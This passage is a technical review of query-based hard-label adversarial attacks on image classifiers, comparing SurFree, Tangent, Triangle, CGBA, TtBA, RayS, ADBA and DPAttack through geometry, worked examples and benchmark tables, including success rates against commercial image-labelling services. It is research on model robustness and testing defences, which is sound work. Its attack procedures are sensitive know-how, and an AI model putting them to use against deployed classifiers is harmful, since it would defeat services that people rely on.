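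$$x_o + r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v).$$

Suppose the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line through $x_b$, and the line's normal makes an unknown angle $\psi$ with $u$. Take the side on which both angles are positive. The point is adversarial when $r\cos(\theta - \psi) \geq d\cos\psi$, which rearranges to

$$\tan\psi \;\geq\; \frac{d/r - \cos\theta}{\sin\theta}.$$

The attacker controls everything on the right and knows nothing about the left. For a given distance $r$, the best choice of $\theta$ is therefore the one that makes the right side smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\cos\theta = r/d$, or

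$$r = d\cos\theta.$$

The right side then equals $\tan\theta$, so the point is adversarial exactly when $\theta \leq \psi$. The points with $r = d\cos\theta$ form a circle whose diameter joins $x_o$ and $x_b$. Along this circle the label changes only once, at $\theta = \psi$, so a binary search over the angle will find the change. The point where the label changes is also the closest boundary point to $x_o$ in the plane, because lines from any point of the circle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle, which makes the line from $x_o$ to this point perpendicular to the boundary.

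In the earlier example, the attacker is at (5, 0) and $\cos\psi = 0.6$. The circle is centred at (2.5, 0) with radius 2.5. Its point at 45 degrees, (2.5, 2.5), is adversarial, but its point at 60 degrees is only 2.5 from the origin, too close to be adversarial. The search ends at 53 degrees, at (1.8, 2.4), which is the nearest adversarial point, at a distance of $5 \times 0.6 = 3$.

The attacker doesn't know which way to turn, so SurFree tests angles in both directions: 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees. It stops at the first adversarial answer, then refines the angle with up to ten more queries. If all six tests fail, it drops the plane and makes the test angles 2 per cent smaller. After a success it makes them about 2 per cent larger, so the angles settle at sizes where about half the planes give an adversarial answer. Each new direction is perpendicular to up to 100 earlier ones, which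 keeps the attacker from testing the same direction twice.

### What a random plane is worth

One plane is enough in two dimensions, but a photograph has $D = 150{,}528$ dimensions. If the boundary is flat and the attacker finds the best point in each of $k$ random planes, the cosine between the current direction and the normal vector grows to about $\sqrt{k/D}$. After 100 planes, the attacker's picture is still about 39 times as far from the original as the nearest adversarial point is. The best turn in the next plane is typically about 6 degrees, which shortens the distance by only half a per cent.

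By the same calculation, attacks that estimate the normal vector do better than SurFree. The analysis of Sign-OPT showed that $Q$ labels give an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is about $\sqrt{2Q/\pi D}$. SurFree matches this only if it finishes a plane in 1.57 queries, and it usually needs several times that many. SurFree's advantage is that every successful plane immediately brings the picture closer to the original, whereas the other attacks leave the picture where it is while they estimate the normal.

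### SurFree in tests

In the ResNet-18 test that compared GeoDA with HopSkipJumpAttack, Maho and colleagues also ran SurFree and QEBA from the same starting pictures. The table gives the share of pictures with an $\ell_2$ distortion below 10 and the final mean distortion. HopSkipJumpAttack's final figure is for the version with smaller samples.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | Mean distortion after 10,000 |
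|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% | 2.72 |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% | 2.09 |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% | 4.63 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13% | 23% | 40% | 3.48 |

SurFree's lead was largest early on, and QEBA overtook it at about 3,750 queries. At a stricter limit of 5, SurFree led QEBA by only one percentage point after 1,000 queries. Results also varied greatly between pictures. After 1,000 queries on a chickadee, SurFree's distortion was 0.9, compared with 20.8 for QEBA. On a king penguin, SurFree's distortion was 5.4, while QEBA and GeoDA both reached 2.6.

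Part of SurFree's lead came from its random directions rather than from the circle. QEBA and GeoDA describe the whole picture as a sum of waves and keep those with the lowest frequencies. SurFree instead describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels separately, as JPEG compression does. The next table gives SurFree's mean distortion with different sources of directions.

| Source of the random directions | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
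|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Whole picture, lowest half of the frequencies | 26.5 | 15.4 |
| Whole picture, lowest quarter | 32.1 | 21.2 |
| 8-by-8 blocks, lowest half | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| 8-by-8 blocks, lowest quarter | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| 8-by-8 blocks, lowest half, scaled to the picture | 17.4 | 10.2 |

In the last row, the attacker makes larger changes to the waves that are already strong in the original. Maho and colleagues chose this version because it did best after 100 queries. They write that keeping a quarter of the frequencies always did worse than keeping half, but in their own figures for unscaled blocks, keeping a quarter did better. With whole-picture waves, SurFree led for only about 800 queries. On handwritten digits, where it used no frequency restriction, it led for about 5,000, so the geometry helps by itself.

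They also tried an optional refinement for curved boundaries, based on Earl's watermark attack. The refinement finds a third boundary point at half the angle, fits a parabola to the three distances and moves to the parabola's minimum. This sometimes shortened the distance considerably, but it takes two more binary searches per plane, and on handwritten digits it slowed the attack on average.

### Tangent Attack

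Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, kept HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate of the normal vector and changed only the jump that follows it. HopSkipJumpAttack jumps a distance $R$ from $x_b$ straight along the estimate. In the new attack, the attacker considers the whole hemisphere of points at that distance on the adversarial side and picks the one from which the line back to $x_o$ crosses the boundary closest to $x_o$. If the boundary is flat, that line is tangent to the hemisphere. The tangent point lies in the plane of $x_o$, $x_b$ and the estimated normal, and the attacker can compute it with a formula, without any queries.

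From (5, 0), with the exact normal vector and $R = 2.5$, HopSkipJumpAttack jumps to (6.5, 2) and its search ends at a distance of 3.71. A search from the tangent point, (3.75, 2.17), ends at 3.26. HopSkipJumpAttack would do nearly as well with a longer jump, reaching 3.35 with $R = 5$.

The Tangent Attack's advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack shrinks in later rounds. In high dimensions the estimated normal is nearly perpendicular to the line from $x_o$ to $x_b$, so HopSkipJumpAttack turns the direction by $\arctan(R/d)$ and the Tangent Attack turns it by $\arcsin(R/d)$. Both use HopSkipJumpAttack's schedule, in which $R$ starts at $d/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. If neither attack has to halve $R$, the angles are 26.6 and 30 degrees in round 4, and 11.3 and 11.5 degrees in round 25. Each attack reaches round 25 at roughly 10,000 queries.

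The tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures fit this. These are the mean distortions for Inception-v3:

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 57.3 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| | Tangent Attack | 52.5 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 95.3 | 52.5 | 30.4 |
| | Tangent Attack | 80.3 | 42.1 | 25.6 |

The Tangent Attack kept its early lead in targeted attacks, which progress more slowly, but lost most of it in untargeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-101, it finished slightly behind, at 4.11 against 4.02.

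If the boundary curves up around $x_b$, the tangent point may fall outside the adversarial region. Halving $R$ would fix this but slow the attack. Ma and colleagues therefore also offer a version that replaces the hemisphere with a narrower half-ellipsoid of the same height, which lifts the tangent point further from the boundary. On ImageNet, the two versions rarely differed by more than 2 per cent.

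### Triangle Attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, start from the triangle formed by the original picture, the current adversarial picture and the next one. Let $\beta$ be the angle at the original and $\alpha$ the angle at the next picture. By the law of sines, the new distance is

$$d_{\text{new}} = d\,\frac{\sin(\alpha + \beta)}{\sin\alpha},$$

which is smaller than $d$ when $\beta + 2\alpha$ exceeds 180 degrees. If $\alpha$ is a right angle, the formula becomes $d\cos\beta$ and the new point lies on SurFree's circle. A larger $\alpha$ puts it inside the circle, closer to the original but less likely to be adversarial. In the example, a turn of 30 degrees leads to a distance of 4.33 on the circle, and to 4.08 if $\alpha$ is 95.7 degrees.

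The attack begins with $\alpha$ at 90 degrees, raises it a little after each success and lowers it by much less after each failure. It keeps $\alpha$ within 5.7 degrees of 90, so it always works close to the circle. Like SurFree, it uses random planes and estimates no normal vector, but it makes only two refinements per plane and doesn't return to the boundary. When Wang and colleagues added a search back to the boundary, the success rate fell steadily as the search became more precise.

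The attack was tested on 200 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 queries each. The table gives success rates on ResNet-18, with the published limits converted to $\ell_2$ distances.

| Attack | Distortion below 38.8 | Below 19.4 | Below 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 83% | 51% | 12.5% |
| GeoDA | 99.5% | 90% | 30.5% |
| SurFree | 98.5% | 87% | 36% |
| Triangle Attack | 100% | 94% | 51.5% |

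The triangle method needs the low-frequency subspace to work well. The attack uses only the lowest 10 per cent of the frequencies, and when it was run on raw pixels instead, its success rate at the strictest limit fell to 3 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tried the attacks on a Tencent image recognition service, using 20 pictures. At the strictest limit, the Triangle Attack succeeded on 8 pictures within 200 queries and on 13 within 1,000. SurFree succeeded on 5 and 10, and GeoDA on 3 and 12.

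The attack stalls with larger budgets. On ResNet-18, it never got more than 60 per cent of pictures below 3.9, even with 10,000 queries. One likely cause is that it abandons a plane unless a turn of at least 11.25 degrees succeeds. From a point on a flat boundary, such a turn can shorten the distance only if the best angle in that plane is more than 5.6 degrees, half the minimum turn. Late in an attack, few random planes have a best angle that large.

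### CGBA: the circle in a better plane

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) keeps SurFree's circle but replaces its random direction $v$ with the normal vector at $x_b$, which the attacker estimates from labels. The attacker then searches along the half of the circle on the estimate's side.

CGBA uses the estimate only to choose the plane, so the estimate's direction within that plane doesn't have to be exact. In the earlier example, where the estimate is (0.71, 0.71), qFool and GeoDA search straight along the estimate and stop at a distance of 3.03. CGBA searches the circle and finds the minimum distance of 3, because the plane contains the true normal. In 150,528 dimensions, no estimated plane contains the true normal, but searching the circle still finds the best point in the plane if the boundary is flat there. Every point on the circle is closer to the original than $x_b$ is,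 so a round can never increase the distortion.

A strongly curved boundary is a problem for this search. Suppose the adversarial region is a disc of radius 2 around (6.2, 1.6). Its edge passes through (5, 0) with the same normal vector as before, but the adversarial point nearest the origin is now 4.40 away, at an angle of 14 degrees. The circle stays inside the disc until 23 degrees, so CGBA stops there, 4.59 from the origin.

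For such cases Reza and colleagues designed CGBA-H. It starts at half the angle between $u$ and the estimated normal and keeps halving the angle until the point on the circle is adversarial. It then searches from that point straight towards the original. With the exact normal vector, the point at 26.6 degrees is not adversarial, but the point at 13.3 degrees is. The straight search then ends at a distance of 4.41 from the original, almost the minimum. On the flat boundary, the point at 26.6 degrees is already adversarial, and CGBA-H stops at a distance of 3.35, farther from the original than CGBA, which reaches 3.

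The two attacks were compared with earlier ones on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures or pairs of pictures and the same starting points. The figures are median distortions.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.3 | 34.6 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 63.1 | 31.9 | 7.87 |
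| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | – | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.6 | 23.0 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 79.0 | 41.7 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.0 | 21.8 | 4.03 |

CGBA-H's lead over the Tangent Attack is surprising because their geometry is almost identical. A tangent from $x_o$ meets the hemisphere's radius at a right angle, so the tangent point also lies on the circle with diameter $x_ox_b$. Both attacks follow this circle in the plane of the estimated normal, move back until they find an adversarial point, and search from there towards the original. They start at different angles. Reza and colleagues also sampled from a low-frequency subspace and used 30 queries for their first estimate, while Ma and colleagues sampled all pixels and used 100. These settings probably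 account for much of the gap.

A better starting picture also helped in targeted attacks. With one random picture of the target class, the first boundary point was at a distance of about 85 from the original. Trying 50 such pictures cut that distance by more than 30 and used about 110 more queries, but the attacker must have those 50 pictures.

### Which boundaries are curved

The two papers give conflicting accounts of the boundary in targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues found that the hemisphere did better in targeted attacks and the half-ellipsoid in untargeted ones, and concluded that the boundary of a single target class is smoother. Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five pictures under each kind of attack and saw the reverse, with narrow, strongly curved regions for targeted attacks.

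Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, measured the boundary's curvature on 50 pairs of pictures by fitting an arc to boundary points found by CGBA's search. On ImageNet, within a distance of 10, the arc's typical radius was about twice the current distance for untargeted attacks and a ninth of it for targeted ones. These results support Reza and colleagues' view. Ma and colleagues inferred theirs from differences that were mostly below 1 per cent on ImageNet.

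An attacker cares about the radius relative to the distance still to go. In Sun's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from about 0.3 to about 5 as that distance shrank. That fits CGBA's results in targeted attacks, where it was the worst method after 1,000 queries but second only to CGBA-H after 20,000. For untargeted attacks, the choice between CGBA and CGBA-H hardly matters, since their medians differ by about 5 per cent.

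Sun then used the measured curvature to improve the attack. The attacker searches a path made up of the nearest points on all the arcs that could join the last two boundary points, rather than only the circle. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 62.8, about 2 per cent below CGBA-H's 63.9. Finding the best point within a plane more exactly therefore gains little, and most of the remaining distance comes from a poor choice of plane.

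The estimated normal is also unreliable within its own plane. On CIFAR-10, Sun compared it with a second estimate that used only test points in the plane. The two differed by 48 degrees when the first round used 10 queries and by 38 degrees when it used 40. A search along the circle corrects this error, but an attack that follows the estimate in a straight line does not.

### TtBA: weighting the normal against the current direction

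Another way to choose a direction in this plane is to add the current direction and the estimated normal, giving the normal a weight $w$:

$$\theta = u + w\,\hat{n}.$$

A larger weight turns the search further from $u$, and no fixed weight suits both the flat boundary of the example and the disc. On the flat boundary, with the exact normal, a weight of 1 gives a distance of 3.35, and larger weights bring the distance ever closer to 3. For the disc, the best weight, 0.4, gives the minimum distance of 4.40, while a weight of 1 gives 4.78.

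TtBA (2025) belongs to this family. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes it as weighting the perturbation direction with its estimated normal vector, under a "two-third" update rule. TtBA also checks the curvature to escape local optima. The paper credits it with superior efficiency among attacks that estimate a normal vector. If the weight adapts well, such an attack can handle both flat and curved boundaries, but it still needs queries to estimate the normal vector.

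### Early progress against late progress

Reza and colleagues say that CGBA refutes SurFree's claim that skipping the normal estimate saves queries. With their chosen settings, CGBA was ahead at every query budget. But when they varied the share of dimensions each attack could use, they found that CGBA's lead at small budgets depended on the subspace. The table gives median distortions for untargeted attacks on 100 pictures.

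| Share of dimensions kept | CGBA, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 | SurFree, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 10.49 | 1.19 | 8.93 | 1.62 |
| 25% | 7.02 | 0.96 | 8.44 | 1.58 |
| 6% | 5.29 | 0.88 | 9.88 | 1.71 |
| 1.6% | 4.72 | 1.05 | 9.29 | 1.73 |
| 0.7% | 4.81 | 1.41 | 10.42 | 1.71 |

With 56 per cent of the dimensions, SurFree was ahead after 1,000 queries and CGBA after 10,000. Skipping the estimate can thus pay off when the budget is small and the space is large. (SurFree's figures at 25 per cent match those from the test on 1,000 pictures exactly, so they may not come from the same 100.)

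The best subspace size for CGBA depends on the query budget, as it did for QEBA. Keeping 1.6 per cent of the dimensions worked best at 1,000 queries and 6 per cent at 10,000. SurFree gained nothing from going below 25 per cent. The flat-boundary calculation doesn't explain why the two attacks differ, since it predicts that a smaller subspace should speed up both.

Of these attacks, the Triangle Attack makes the largest share of its progress early. In the ResNet-50 comparison it was ahead of SurFree after 1,000 queries, but its distortion fell by only a quarter over the next 19,000, while SurFree's fell by almost nine tenths. The early lead isn't consistent either. On VGG-16, Reza and colleagues measured a distortion of 7.42 for the Triangle Attack after 1,000 queries and 6.01 for SurFree, although Wang and colleagues had found the Triangle Attack ahead on the same type of network.

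An attacker with a large query budget can change methods partway. Wang and colleagues ran the Triangle Attack for 2,000 queries and then added QEBA's estimate of the normal vector. This combination brought 95 per cent of pictures below a distortion of 3.9 with 7,000 queries, while the best older attack reached 92 per cent with 9,000.

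## 2020–2026: searching over directions made of plus and minus signs

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attacker who has changed one colour value by 0.05 can change all the others by 0.05 without increasing the distortion. From 2020, several groups built attacks on this fact, which choose only whether each colour value goes up or down and change them all by the same amount. A direction is a vector $s$ with $D$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the altered picture is $x_o + rs$, with values clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The radius $r$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distortion. Finding the $s$ with the smallest radius is OPT's ray-distance problem restricted to a finite set of directions.

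### When signs are enough

For a flat boundary, the earlier formula for the ray distance, converted to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, becomes

$$r(s) = \frac{h}{n^\top s}$$

when $n^\top s$ is positive. Otherwise the ray never reaches $O$. The radius is smallest when every entry of $s$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $n$. This is also GeoDA's answer for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no other change of any kind does better.

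The plane in the earlier example, where $h = 3$ and $n = (0.6, 0.8)$, has only four directions made of plus and minus signs. The direction (1, 1) reaches $O$ at a radius of $3/1.4$, or about 2.14, which is the best possible. The direction (−1, 1) reaches it at a radius of 15, and (1, −1) and (−1, −1) never reach it.

On a curved boundary, the best answer may not lie along any sign direction. For example, an attacker can reach the last section's disc, which has radius 2 and centre (6.2, 1.6), without changing either coordinate by more than 4.2, but all four diagonal rays miss it.

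*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) gives two reasons for using signs anyway. The first is that if the loss that a white-box attacker maximises were linear, its maximum within an $\ell_\infty$ limit would lie at a corner of the permitted cube, where every value has changed by the full amount. This is proved only for linear models. The second is that earlier experiments on real networks had found that a strong white-box attack mostly ends at such corners.

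### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

A colour image of the usual size has $2^{150{,}528}$ sign vectors, a number with more than 45,000 digits, so the attacker needs a way to search them. RayS works as follows:

1. Start with a vector of all ones, which brightens every colour value equally.
2. Flip all the signs in one block of the vector. The first block is the whole vector, followed by the two halves, the four quarters and so on.
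3. Query the new direction at the smallest radius found so far. If the picture is not adversarial, undo the flip.
4. If it is adversarial, run a binary search for the new, smaller radius and keep the flip.

Suppose the attacker's current direction in the plane is (−1, 1), whose radius is 15. Flipping both signs gives (1, −1). The point (15, −15) is not adversarial, so the attacker rejects this direction after one query. Flipping only the first sign gives (1, 1). The point (15, 15) is adversarial, and a binary search finds that this direction's radius is 2.14. Flipping the second sign from there gives (1, −1) again, which the attacker rejects after one query because (2.14, −2.14) is not adversarial.

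Sign-OPT uses the same one-query test but adds up the answers to estimate a gradient. RayS, which has no step size to tune, uses each answer only to decide whether to run a binary search on a candidate direction.

On a flat boundary, flipping a block $B$ changes $n^\top s$ by $-2\sum_{i \in B} n_i s_i$, so the flip helps exactly when the wrong signs in the block outweigh the right ones. If the two nearly balance, the flip gains almost nothing, however many signs are wrong. Chen and Gu expect large blocks to work because neighbouring parts of an image's gradient tend to be similar.

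They also prove that a version that flips one sign at a time ends, given enough queries, at a direction that no single flip can improve. This direction is guaranteed to be the best overall only if the boundary is flat. Even trying each flip once on an ImageNet picture takes at least 150,528 queries, so in practice the attack never reaches such a direction.

### How well RayS worked

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 pictures from each dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives untargeted results for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The medians cover successful attacks only.

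| Attack | ResNet-50 (ImageNet), success | Median queries | CIFAR-10 network, success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 656 | 31.0% | 1,531 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 60.1% | 1,649 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 19.9% | 183 | 99.7% | 714 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 99.8% | 344 |

HopSkipJumpAttack's median of 183 on ImageNet describes only the easiest fifth of the pictures. Its low success rate there is also suspicious, because in its original test on ResNet-50 its median distortion was already 0.017 after 5,000 queries. It must therefore have succeeded on more than half the pictures at a limit of 0.05. Later papers report the same low rates as Chen and Gu. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 15 per cent of pictures with 100 queries and on only 21 per cent with 5,000. The attack improved so little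 with 50 times as many queries that it had probably stalled, perhaps because of an implementation or a setting that these papers share.

The original figures are a fairer measure of the gain. HopSkipJumpAttack's median distortion was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so it needed somewhat more than 1,000 to bring half its pictures below 0.05. RayS needed about 300. The two attacks were tested on different pictures, but a threefold or fourfold saving in queries is more believable than a rise in success from 20 to nearly 100 per cent.

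Fairly crude patterns often worked. Half of the successful RayS attacks on ResNet-50 used 296 queries or fewer. RayS needs 511 queries to test every block down to those of 588 values, so none of those attacks can have used a smaller block.

### A check on defences

Chen and Gu also used RayS to test five CIFAR-10 networks defended by some form of adversarial training. The table gives the networks' accuracy on 1,000 pictures under attacks limited to a change of 0.031. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps. The fourth column shows results for an attack that takes the same steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss. RayS could make up to 40,000 queries per picture.

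| Training method | No attack | PGD | PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, the white-box attacks did slightly better than RayS, as expected. On the other three, RayS did much better, so these networks had looked robust only because the gradient attacks were failing. The three methods with the highest reported robustness were the three weakest under RayS.

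Chen and Gu blame the losses that the white-box attacks use. The standard loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so two pictures can have the same loss even if only one of them has a wrong class close behind the correct one. RayS instead compares distances to the boundary, and a shorter distance is always better for the attacker. The results partly support this explanation, because attacks that used the same loss mostly gave similar accuracies, whether or not they had access to gradients.

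### ADBA: comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS still needs a binary search for every flip that it keeps, which takes about 10 queries for a precision of 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the Triangle Attack; preprint 2024, AAAI 2025) avoids most of these searches. Early in an attack, the radius is usually far above the limit, so its exact value hardly matters and the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better.

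Each round of ADBA creates two candidate directions, each by flipping one of two neighbouring blocks in the current direction. The attacker queries both at the current radius. If neither is adversarial, the attacker keeps the old direction. If only one is, it becomes the new direction and the recorded radius stays the same. If both are, the attacker tests them together at a smaller radius, then keeps decreasing the radius when both succeed and increasing it when both fail, until only one succeeds. That candidate becomes the new direction, and the attacker records the radius at which it succeeded.

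The recorded radius is therefore only an upper limit on the true one, so the attack can replace a good direction with a worse one. Suppose the attacker in the plane holds (−1, 1) with a recorded radius of 16. The two candidates are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and only the first is adversarial at 16. The attacker accepts it after two queries but records 16, although the true radius is 2.14. In the next round, the candidates are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The first is adversarial at 16, so the attacker returns to the direction it just left. In a real picture, the attack moves on to other blocks, but it can still make this kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues accept this risk because, in preliminary tests, comparing each winner with the old direction doubled the queries and improved the result very little.

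### Choosing the shared radius

A shared radius separates the candidates only if it falls between their true radii. Let $a$ be the probability that a candidate's true radius is below the shared one. If the two candidates are independent and follow the same distribution, the chance of separating them is

$$2a(1 - a),$$

which is largest, at one half, when $a = 1/2$. The best choice is therefore the median of the distribution. The attacker then needs two attempts on average, with two queries each, so four queries decide between the candidates.

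To find the median without extra queries, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to radii they had measured in advance. According to this curve, most candidates have a radius close to the current one, which makes sense because they differ from the current direction in only one block. The median is about 73 per cent of the current radius, while simple halving would try 50 per cent.

ADBA-md, the version with the median, used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round in the paper's tests. This agrees only loosely with the predicted four, because the average includes rounds that stopped after two queries when neither candidate worked. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the two candidates have the same signs outside two blocks.

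The next table gives the mean number of queries per successful untargeted attack on ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures per network, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every method in the table succeeded on at least 97.9 per cent of pictures, so failures hardly affect the comparison.

| Network | RayS | ADBA with halving | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 | 237 | 198 |
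| ResNet-50 | 1,244 | 769 | 686 |
| Inception-v3 | 672 | 461 | 418 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1,005 | 768 | 652 |
| DenseNet-161 | 734 | 486 | 458 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 | 428 | 343 |

ADBA-md needed 35 to 58 per cent fewer queries than RayS. Most of the saving came from sharing a radius, since choosing the median instead of halving saved only another 6 to 20 per cent. Each comparison using the median took fewer queries but shortened the radius less, so the attack needed more rounds.

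Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing a ten-query search with four queries should reduce the total number of queries by a factor of 2.5. The measured factors are between 1.5 and 2.4, partly because RayS already rejects bad candidates with a single query, which leaves little to save on those candidates.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, RayS needed a median of 339 queries on Inception-v3, close to the 370 that Chen and Gu had measured. On ResNet-50 it needed 721, compared with Chen and Gu's 296. Wang and colleagues used the latest published weights for each network, and different ResNet-50 weights may explain the gap.

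### DPAttack: a starting pattern from the picture itself

A vector of all ones is a poor starting direction because it only brightens the picture, and networks are quite robust to that. DPAttack, introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, starts instead with a pattern that the attacker computes from the original picture without any queries.

The attacker divides the picture into small square blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of waves, as SurFree does. The attacker then measures how much each wave's strength varies from block to block and adds random noise to the waves, with more noise for those that vary more. Finally, the attacker turns the result back into a picture and keeps only the sign of each pixel's change. Photographs vary most in their low frequencies, so the signs form patches instead of changing at random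 from pixel to pixel.

On ResNet-50, the boundary was at a mean radius of 0.078 along such a pattern, compared with 0.36 along Gaussian noise and 0.52 along the starting direction of RayS. Because 0.078 is already close to the limit of 0.05, an attack that starts from such a pattern sometimes succeeds almost at once. With a fixed block size, it fooled ResNet-50 on 37 per cent of pictures within 10 queries.

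The paper explains this success by arguing that networks are most sensitive to the waves that vary most in pictures. To measure sensitivity, the researchers added noise to one wave at a time in 1,000 pictures and recorded how much the loss rose. For the transformer ViT-B/32, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, to which the networks were far more sensitive. The explanation does not fit ResNet-50 well, even though the start worked there.

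A simpler explanation is that almost any coarse pattern beats a uniform change. The researchers also tried stripes of alternating sign, which use nothing from the picture. The stripes' median radius on ResNet-50 was 0.072, close to the computed pattern's 0.069. The means differed more, at 0.108 for the stripes and 0.078 for the computed pattern, so the picture's statistics seem to help mainly with harder pictures.

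### Flipping whole patches

After initialization, DPAttack compares pairs of flips at a shared radius, as ADBA does, but it groups the signs differently. RayS and ADBA cut the vector into equal pieces, which can split a patch of equal signs or join parts of two patches. DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs as one unit and flips groups of whole runs. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the sign vector for an ImageNet picture has about 11,000 runs, averaging 14 values each. When only one candidate in a pair succeeds, the attack also stores it and compares it with later ones, which reduces the risk of going back to a worse direction.

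The choice of blocks matters as much as the start. The table gives success rates within 500 queries for different combinations of starts and blocks. The full DPAttack start chooses between the computed pattern and a pattern of coloured squares.

| Start | Flips | ViT-B/32 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | equal pieces | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Computed pattern | equal pieces | 75.5% | 28.5% |
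| Computed pattern | whole runs | 85.5% | 47.0% |
| Full DPAttack start | whole runs | 85.5% | 50.5% |

With equal pieces, the computed pattern was no better than all ones on the first network and much worse on the second, apparently because cutting across the patches removed the advantage of starting from that pattern.

The researchers compared complete attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, again at a limit of 0.05. Here DPAttack chose its block size separately for each picture, which takes about 15 queries per picture.

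| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

The lead over ADBA was 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries and 4 points at 1,000, and all three attacks reached 100 per cent by 5,000. The lead lasted longer against a large CLIP model, where the success rate after 1,000 queries was 78.5 per cent, compared with 61.0 per cent for ADBA. It was much smaller on adversarially trained networks, where the corresponding figures were 48.5 and 45.0 per cent on ImageNet and 21.0 and 20.0 per cent on CIFAR-10.

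The researchers also tested DPAttack and ADBA on four commercial image-labelling services, allowing changes of at most 0.05. Depending on the service, DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 per cent of pictures and ADBA on 33 to 83 per cent.

### Whether sign flips recover the gradient

The paper claims to be the first to prove that attacks like RayS approach the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes one step, changing every colour value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The claim is correct on a flat boundary, because flipping single signs eventually makes each one match the corresponding sign in the normal vector. But that takes at least one query per colour value, and the attacks succeed with a few hundred queries. The paper offers two theorems about the general case.

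The first concerns random sign vectors, which RayS does not use. It states that among

$$m \geq \ln(1/\delta)\, e^{C D \zeta^2}$$

random sign vectors, at least one has a cosine of $\zeta$ or more with the gradient, with probability $1 - \delta$. Here $C$ is a constant of at least 1. For a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, an even chance and $C = 1$, this requires about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ vectors. (The paper prints $1.5^{13}$, which is only about 195.) For the usual ImageNet picture, the number has more than 650 digits.

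The theorem is also false for some gradients. If the gradient is nonzero for only one colour value, its cosine with every sign vector is either $1/\sqrt{D}$ or $-1/\sqrt{D}$. On CIFAR-10 these are about 0.018 and -0.018, so no sign vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient, however many are tried.

The second theorem does concern RayS with its shrinking blocks. If $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, $G$ an upper limit on the size of its components and $s$ the final direction, then

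$$\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L)^\top s \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert_1}{G}\,(1 - \varpi).$$

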